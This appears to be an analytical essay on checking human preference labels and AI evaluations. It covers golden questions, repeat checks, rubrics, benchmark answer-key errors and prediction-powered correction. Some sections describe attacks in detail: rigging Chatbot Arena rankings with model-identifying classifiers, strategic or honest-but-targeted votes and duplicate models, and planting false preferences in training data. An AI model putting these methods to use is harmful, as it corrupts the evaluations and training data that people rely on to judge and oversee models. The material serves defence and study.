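Genuine disagreement makes careless contributors hard to identify. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a contributor who reads a share η of the pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. An expert then labels some of the same pairs. If careful members of the public choose the first response with probability p, and the expert chooses it with probability q, the contributor and the expert agree with probability

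1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

When people split 60/40 on a pair, and the expert is as likely as anyone else to choose either item, a careful contributor agrees with the expert 52% of the time and someone guessing at random agrees 50% of the time. To tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the expert would have to check about 6,800 such pairs. On pairs that split 95/5, the careful contributor agrees 90.5% of the time, and about ten checks are enough.

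Real data fall between these extremes. In three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked pairs to separate careful contributors from partly careless ones. For a contributor who labels 1,000 pairs a week, that is 10% to 50% of the week's work, so the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

The obvious remedy is to test people only on pairs with a clear winner. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by largely the same researchers, analyzes how contributors would respond to such a test. In its setup, a company pays everyone a base wage, plus a bonus to each contributor whose estimated carefulness on n golden questions passes a threshold. Contributors know the rule and weigh effort against the chance of the bonus when deciding how hard to work.

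If effort were fixed at a level above the bar, the chance of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially as n grew. Doubling the number of questions would roughly square it, turning 1% into 0.01%. But a contributor who faces a more precise test can afford to relax until their effort is only just above the bar. The safety margin they keep shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), and at the effort level the company wants, the chance of failing shrinks only as

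Θ(1/√(n log n)).

The Θ means that this is the true rate, up to constant factors. Going from 100 golden questions to 400 therefore cuts the chance of failure by a factor of about 2.3, far less than one would expect from ordinary statistics. The company's loss from not being able to observe effort directly shrinks at least as fast, and in the worst case no faster. Because the constants are unknown, the result can't be used to calculate how many questions a particular project needs.

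A bonus that rises steadily with the score works better by this measure. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's loss then shrinks as 1/n, so quadrupling the number of questions cuts it to a quarter, and that no other payment rule achieves a faster rate. This kind of bonus sets no bar for contributors to stay just above. The disadvantage, according to the golden-questions paper, is that the company has less control over exactly how much care contributors take.

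The theory leads to two criteria for golden questions. The first is the familiar rule that they should match ordinary items in format and distribution. The second is that their answers should be highly certain, because an unexpected answer to a contested question may simply be a different opinion.

The researchers use an existing reward model to find such questions. If it predicts that people will prefer the first response with probability p̂, the certainty of the pair is 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|, which ranges from 0 when p̂ is 1/2 to 1 when p̂ is 0 or 1. The researchers take the pairs with the highest certainty, and experts can then remove unsuitable ones. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded one for over 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. One of the six datasets contained ratings by GPT-4 rather than by people.

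### The test on Prolific

The researchers tried this with 90 workers on Prolific, who had to choose the safer of two responses to questions such as how to smuggle weapons across a border. Each worker judged nine pairs, two of which were control items, and received £1 plus a bonus of £0.50 for getting both right. For 45 workers, the control items were golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a traditional kind of attention check. The researchers then compared the workers' accuracy on the other seven pairs:

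| Control items | Accuracy of workers who got both right | Accuracy of the rest | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated the better workers from the worse ones more clearly, as the theory predicts, but the gap was only four percentage points wider, less than a third of one question out of seven. Luck alone would typically change that difference by about five points, even if each group of 45 had divided evenly into passes and failures.

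The instructed checks could also fail workers who read both responses and chose the safer one, as the main instructions asked. The researchers assigned the required answer at random, and in one example it was the more harmful response, advice on making a former partner feel bad online. This flaw may explain why workers who failed the instructed checks still did fairly well on the other pairs.

A more serious limitation is that pairs whose right answer is known for certain are usually easy. In the researchers' model, careless people answer at random, so an easy question exposes them at least as well as a hard one. Real careless people may skim and choose whichever response looks more polite. Skimming is enough to pass when one response is a refusal and the other a smuggling guide, but not when two decent answers differ in a detail.

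The experiment could not test this because the seven ordinary pairs were also easy. The researchers had kept only pairs for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 0.9. The results therefore show that performance on very clear pairs is associated with performance on fairly clear ones, but not how well golden questions predict care on the contested pairs that make up much of real preference data.

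### Whose answers the test rejects

Choosing golden questions with a reward model also favours people whose preferences match the model's scores. Suppose a project uses 20 golden questions and requires 17 correct answers. 70% of contributors have preferences close to the model's scores and give the expected answer 90% of the time. The other 30% care more about brevity and give the expected answer 75% of the time. About 87% of the first group pass, but only 23% of the second, even though nobody has been careless. The minority's share of the workforce falls from 30% to 10%. Weighting contributors by the log-odds of their giving the expected answer would reduce the minority's influence less than a pass mark does, but each member would still have half the influence of someone in the majority.

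If the developer trains its next reward model on answers from the people who passed, and uses that model to choose the next golden questions, the minority's preferences become rarer with each round. Expert review helps only if the experts notice that a question is about taste.

The reward model may also be confident about things people disagree on. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI models agreed with one another on about 80% of comparisons but with people on only about 70%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found a wider gap where preferences were personal. Participants compared responses to their own past questions, where one response drew on facts about them. Existing reward models received the same facts but picked the preferred response in only 58.8% of cases where people had a strong preference. Automatic judges also chose the personalised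 response considerably more often than people did. Golden questions chosen this way would reward contributors for preferring personalised responses.

*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) gives some evidence that quality filters affect groups differently. The researchers filtered judgements of offensive language with CrowdTruth, a method that rates people largely by how well they agree with others. Removing the low-rated people changed which differences between political groups, and between genders, were statistically significant. A developer who saw only the filtered data would have drawn different conclusions about which groups disagreed, although the result does not show that the people removed had been careful.

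### Keeping the votes

An alternative to giving each pair a single label is to use the distribution of votes. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so developers can use the distribution for those sets. Ten votes give only a rough estimate, since the standard error on a 60/40 split is about 15 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 100 votes.

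Votes also show only people's preferences among the responses offered. The researchers give the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but votes cannot show this if every response offered is secular. In a survey of 15,000 people, English-language responses from 21 AI models matched only 41% of people's preferences on two broad dimensions of values. Asking a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%.

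*CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) keeps less information but needs fewer answers. Several people each rank three of five responses. If the combined rankings form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, the method treats all three as tied. This avoids picking an arbitrary winner, but a tie doesn't show whether people were indifferent or sharply divided.

Recording disagreement is useful only if the reward model can learn from it. *Diverging Preferences* found that ordinary Bradley-Terry models did not, even when trained on every individual vote. Given one pair of responses that divided people and one on which they agreed, these models identified the divisive pair slightly less than half the time. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The best of these identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time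 in one dataset and 65% in the other, which is better but still too unreliable to replace asking several people.

### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose testing contributors against themselves. The project repeats some pairs and counts how often each person makes the same choice. If a careful person is effectively guessing on a share δ of pairs, the probability of a match is

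1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

Repeating pairs needs no expert and does not penalise unusual tastes. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies a δ of 0.64 if all ten participants were fully careful, whereas the researchers expect δ to be small. Even at that δ, about 80 repeated pairs would distinguish a careful person from a coin-flipper, compared with 6,800 expert checks on pairs where opinion splits 60/40. Expert checks are more efficient where nearly everyone agrees on the winner.

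Repeats cannot detect a consistent shortcut. Someone who always picks the longer response, or whatever a chatbot recommends, can get a perfect score. Swapping the order of the two responses catches people who always choose the first, but not people who use these other shortcuts. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that contributors can also be consistent while judging different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

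Removing inconsistent raters can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so, average harm ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were only random noise, removing those raters should have barely changed the average.

Reading behaviour may help distinguish careless answers from difficult choices. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people moved through the text as they compared responses. People who reread were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice were more likely to disagree. A contributor who goes back and forth like this and then gives a minority answer probably found the choice difficult, which is not a reason to withhold their pay.

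### Writing down what counts as better

A project can also reduce disagreement by defining "better". Anthropic largely let its early crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, according to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025). The trained team in *Play Favorites* had detailed guidelines, and its scores matched those of more experienced annotators 91% of the time on average. With guidelines this detailed, control items can have right answers. If the rule is to choose the shorter of two complete answers, a contributor who picks the longer one has made a mistake.

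Some developers use a rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness, relevance and respect for the user's constraints. A person or model judges each criterion, and a formula combines the results into a score. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* derived its criteria from people's choices and learned a weight for each. The weighted rubric predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without a rubric.

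Detailed rules make contributors easier to check because the guideline writers settle questions on which contributors might otherwise disagree, such as how much length should count against an answer. High agreement then shows that contributors applied the rules, whether or not users would have chosen those rules. This is usually what a developer wants for factual accuracy, but for tone, humour or political balance it means the developer has replaced the public's taste with its own.

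### Planted preferences

Some false preferences are planted deliberately. *SAFER* (2025) cites experiments in which false preferences making up well under 1% of the training data changed how the trained model behaved. Ordinary noise is far more common, and Liu and colleagues cite rates above 20% in many preference datasets. Planted preferences all push in the same direction, so they don't partly cancel out as random mistakes do.

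Golden questions and other control items rarely expose someone who lies only about certain items. Repeating questions doesn't help, since an attacker can easily tell the same lie twice. On a contested pair, the lie looks like one more minority opinion. A developer who has kept each person's votes can look for accounts that keep taking the same unusual side on one subject, although honest people who share a conviction would look much the same.

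## Public votes and answer keys in AI evaluation

Preference judgements also determine how finished models rank. The best-known ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website also called LMArena, where anyone can use AI models for free and vote on their responses. Like reCAPTCHA, it relies on strangers, but it has no known answers to test them with. Other evaluations use only questions with known answers. A developer gives the model a fixed exam and marks it against an answer key, so the score is reliable only if the key is right.

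### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request and sees responses from two models labelled A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site chooses the models, and the visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, using the scale of chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins only 51.4% of the time. A small shift in the votes can therefore change the order of models with similar scores.

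Many visitors to Chatbot Arena want an answer to their request, so they have some reason to read the responses. But they write the requests themselves, so there is no stored correct choice to check their votes against. A vote for the weaker model could be dishonest, careless or a matter of taste. reCAPTCHA could discard an answer if the same person misread the control word, but Chatbot Arena has to judge voters by their behaviour.

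*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) lists Chatbot Arena's protections. The site already detected bots, limited each user's activity, searched for suspicious voting patterns and threw out votes if a response named the model. It was also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, which by then no longer asked users to transcribe words.

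### How many votes it takes to rig the ranking

An attacker who wants to promote a model first has to recognise its responses. Huang and colleagues did this by sending the same requests to 22 models many times and training a simple classifier on the words they used. With the best requests, the classifier recognised most models more than 95% of the time.

They then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted for the chosen model whenever the classifier detected it and otherwise did not vote.

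| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Requests sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attack needs few votes, but each model appeared in less than 2% of the pairs, so the attacker had to send many requests to find the target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other pairs as well. If the model just above the target loses to some third model, its score falls and the target may overtake it. The attacker therefore identifies both models in every pair and casts whichever vote helps the target most. One version of the attack chooses votes using the full record of past votes, and the other uses only the published scores.

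With 20,000 rigged votes, this strategy raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only on pairs that included it. The target gained five or six places even when it never appeared in the pairs. The paper's abstract mentions gains from only hundreds of votes, but its main simulations used 20,000. They also assumed that the attacker always knew which models were responding. When the attacker could not identify half of the pairs, the gain fell to four to six places.

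### Defences against vote rigging

Min and colleagues tested three defences:

| Defence | Effect | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspend users who keep casting the same vote | Removed about 80% of the gain for attackers who abstain when the target is absent | Attackers can vote at random instead |
| Flag users whose votes differ from the normal pattern | Detected the version of the attack that uses past votes | Making about 20% of that version's votes normal cut detection to 20% and the gain by less than 15%; the version that uses only published scores was hard to detect even unchanged |
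| Discard a vote if the loser had been expected to win more than 70% of the time | Cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven | Also discards honest votes |

The third defence would also exaggerate differences between models, even if nobody had cheated. If one model wins 75% of its contests against another, discarding every upset makes it appear to win all of them.

Huang and colleagues suggest another way to expose attackers who use the published ranking to imitate ordinary visitors' votes. If the site publishes slightly altered scores, these attackers' votes will follow the alterations, while honest votes will not. The true scores then work rather like the answer to a hidden control item. The drawback is that the public sees a less accurate ranking, especially if the alterations are large enough to catch attackers reliably.

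Adding pairs with an obvious winner would help less, because an attacker can answer those honestly and lie about the close ones. The contributor who mislabelled reviews of a single brand was similarly selective.

Other defences are meant to make rigging expensive. Huang and colleagues estimate that the classifier costs $440, almost the whole cost of an attack on an unprotected site. Requiring a CAPTCHA for each of 206,000 requests would add only about $206 at the 2010 price of $1 per thousand. Refusing repeated requests looks more effective, because they estimate that preparing a new one costs about $2.20, or some $450,000 for the same attack. But Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on requests that were not in its training data, so an attacker may not have to pay this for each one.

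Both teams told Chatbot Arena about the problem in 2024, and Huang and colleagues worked with its developers on countermeasures. In a note in their paper, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that nobody had tried, since the most effective attacks are designed to look like ordinary voting. For ethical reasons, neither team tested its attack on the live site, so the simulations don't show how many rigged votes would have got past the existing checks.

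### Manipulation with honest votes

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) describe two attacks in *Leaderboard Hacking* that need no false votes. In one, the attacker sends the kind of requests that the model being promoted handles well, then votes sincerely. On a public dataset of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, adding up to 10,000 votes on Hungarian requests moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. Choosing requests by other traits, such as creativity or mathematical content, worked about as well, so filtering out Hungarian requests would not solve the problem.

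The other attack adds models to the ranking. If every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks them in order of average win rate. Suppose model A wins 45% of its contests with B, 80% with C and 55% with D, while B wins 60% with C and 70% with D. B leads with an average of 61.7% to A's 60%. If someone then submits an identical copy of C, A's average rises to 65% and B's falls to 61.3%, so A takes the lead although neither model has changed. In the real data, ten copies of a well-chosen model raised one target from 19th to fourth. Adding copies and then choosing favourable requests moved one model up 45 places, although only nine models gained more than ten places.

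Fleisig and colleagues also simplified dishonest voting by having the attacker vote for the target model if it appears and for the weaker model if it does not, which avoids recalculating the scores after each vote. Gaining two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 rigged votes, or 2% of the total. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the same gain would take about 100,000 rigged votes on LMArena's main text ranking, which has more than five million votes.

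Having many participants protects a ranking less than it protected reCAPTCHA's labels. Halving the attackers' share of answers cut their chance of getting a false transcription accepted to about an eighth. Halving their share of votes in a ranking only halves their influence, because every vote has some effect.

The researchers propose giving equal weight to different groups of requests and preventing users from viewing many pairs without voting. They also tested a scoring method that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this method, the largest gain from added copies fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

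### When the answer key is wrong

A benchmark avoids the need for voters by scoring models against stored answers. Each question works like a control item, except that it tests a model instead of a human contributor. If a share ρ of the stored answers is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 1 − ρ, and an otherwise correct model that repeats those errors scores higher.

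Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it. Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and a question went to human reviewers only if leading AI models failed it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this condition.

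Keeping only the questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and no model happened to match them, all 3,500 would have passed. They would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed, and the reviewers would have had to find them.

Many wrong answers probably remained in the answer key for Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, concluded that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). When the organisers checked a similar subset, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found 16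 with incorrect or physically impossible answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One depended on how many load cycles a material must survive. One million and ten million are both standard choices, but the key accepted only the result for ten million.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every question in Humanity's Last Exam for *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 questions as published, corrected 1,143 and could not settle 689. The corrected group includes questions whose only fault was in the written explanation, which does not affect scores. One question with a wrong answer was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. It asked how often the larger model would accept the draft if both models were the same. The correct answer is always, but the answer key put the rate slightly lower because of rounding differences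 in the hardware.

On the revised exam, models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. The three highest-scoring models stayed in the same order, so the errors had distorted the scores more than the ranking at the top. The gains may be somewhat too large, because the checkers used AI models' answers as evidence, and a plausible answer could have influenced the experts who made the final decisions.

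### Tests that reject correct work

For programming benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes tests the model cannot see. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently.

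In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the instructions. A programmer could fix the fault and still fail the tests by choosing another name. Other tests checked for features that the instructions did not include.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

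Models could also pass the faulty tests if they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce details of some problems or solutions. Success on such problems suggests that the answers have leaked. Similarly, if a control item had a faulty answer key, only workers who had obtained the key would be expected to pass.

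OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 problems were also broken. Models had reached 80.3% on it, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some tests were so incomplete that partial solutions could pass, which makes a model look better than it is.

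### Demoting a bad control item

reCAPTCHA's provision for demoting control words that visitors kept failing would not work for HLE, because the organisers chose questions that models fail. People had already managed to read every control word, so repeated failures were a surprise and suggested a mistake. On HLE, they are what the examiners wanted.

Agreement among the models marked wrong is a better sign of an error in the answer key. Models that find a question too hard will often give different wrong answers. If several models confidently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key should be checked. Zhai and colleagues found a strong association between models' confidence and errors in the questions or answers. Models can also share a mistake, and changing the key automatically would then make that mistake the official answer, so an expert has to decide whether to change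 it.

A benchmark is also harder to change than a pool of control words. reCAPTCHA could drop a word without anybody noticing, but removing or correcting a benchmark question makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Developers can keep both versions and rerun older models on the corrected one, as Zhai and colleagues did.

### Correcting cheap labels with a small trusted sample

A developer can use trusted answers to measure the average error in a large set of cheap labels and subtract it, instead of testing people or models one at a time. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this method in *Science* in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. The cheap labels often come from an AI judge, a model that grades other models' responses.

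Suppose that an AI judge approves 80% of a chatbot's responses in a random sample of 10,000. Experts and the judge both grade another 400, also chosen at random. The judge approves 312 of these. In 40 of those cases, the experts reject the response, and they approve 12 that the judge rejected. The judge's approval rate is therefore too high by

(40 − 12) / 400 = 7 percentage points,

and the corrected estimate is 80% − 7% = 73%. The experts' own approval rate for the 400 is 284/400, or 71%. The correction gives a higher figure because the judge's grades suggest that these 400 responses were slightly worse than average.

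*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average for samples of any size, and gives a formula for its variance. If n responses have only the judge's grade and m have both grades, the variance is

p(1 − p)/n + (share of disagreements − bias²)/m,

where p is the judge's approval rate and the bias is its average error. Here that is 0.16/10,000 + (0.13 − 0.0049)/400, which gives these results:

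| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone, 10,000 responses | 80% | ±0.8 points, ignoring the judge's bias |
| Experts alone, 400 responses | 71% | ±4.4 points |
| Judge corrected by experts | 73% | ±3.6 points |

The judge's narrow margin of error is misleading because grading more responses doesn't reduce the judge's bias. With the correction, 400 expert grades are about as informative as 600 would be alone. That is a useful saving, but the developer still needs several hundred.

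A poor judge can make the estimate worse. When two models are evenly matched, a single human vote has a variance of 0.25. The three AI models in *Automated Concept Discovery* disagreed with people on about 30% of comparisons. If such a judge favours neither side, its disagreements have a variance of 0.30, so the correction is noisier than the human votes alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. In this example, the best weight is 40%, which makes 100 human votes as precise as about 119 would be without the judge. A judge that agrees with people only 70% of the time therefore cannot replace many human votes, however many responses it grades.

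*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the method to rankings of models. Unlike most earlier versions, it allows the choice of which models to compare to depend on previous votes, so a developer can collect more human votes where the order is still uncertain. Its margins of error remain valid even if people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

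The trusted sample must be random, or the error measured on it may not apply to the other grades. Even a random sample corrects only the average. The developer in the example knows that the judge's grades are about seven points too high on average, but not which of the 10,000 grades are wrong, so the correction cannot produce a clean set of labels for training.

The same arithmetic could correct public votes. A site like Chatbot Arena could ask a vetted panel to judge a random sample of its comparisons, then subtract the average difference between the public's votes and the panel's from the overall public result. This would remove much of the effect of rigged votes without the site having to identify the attackers. It would also remove honest differences in taste between the public and the panel. The panel would be judging answers to other people's requests, sometimes without knowing what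 those people wanted.
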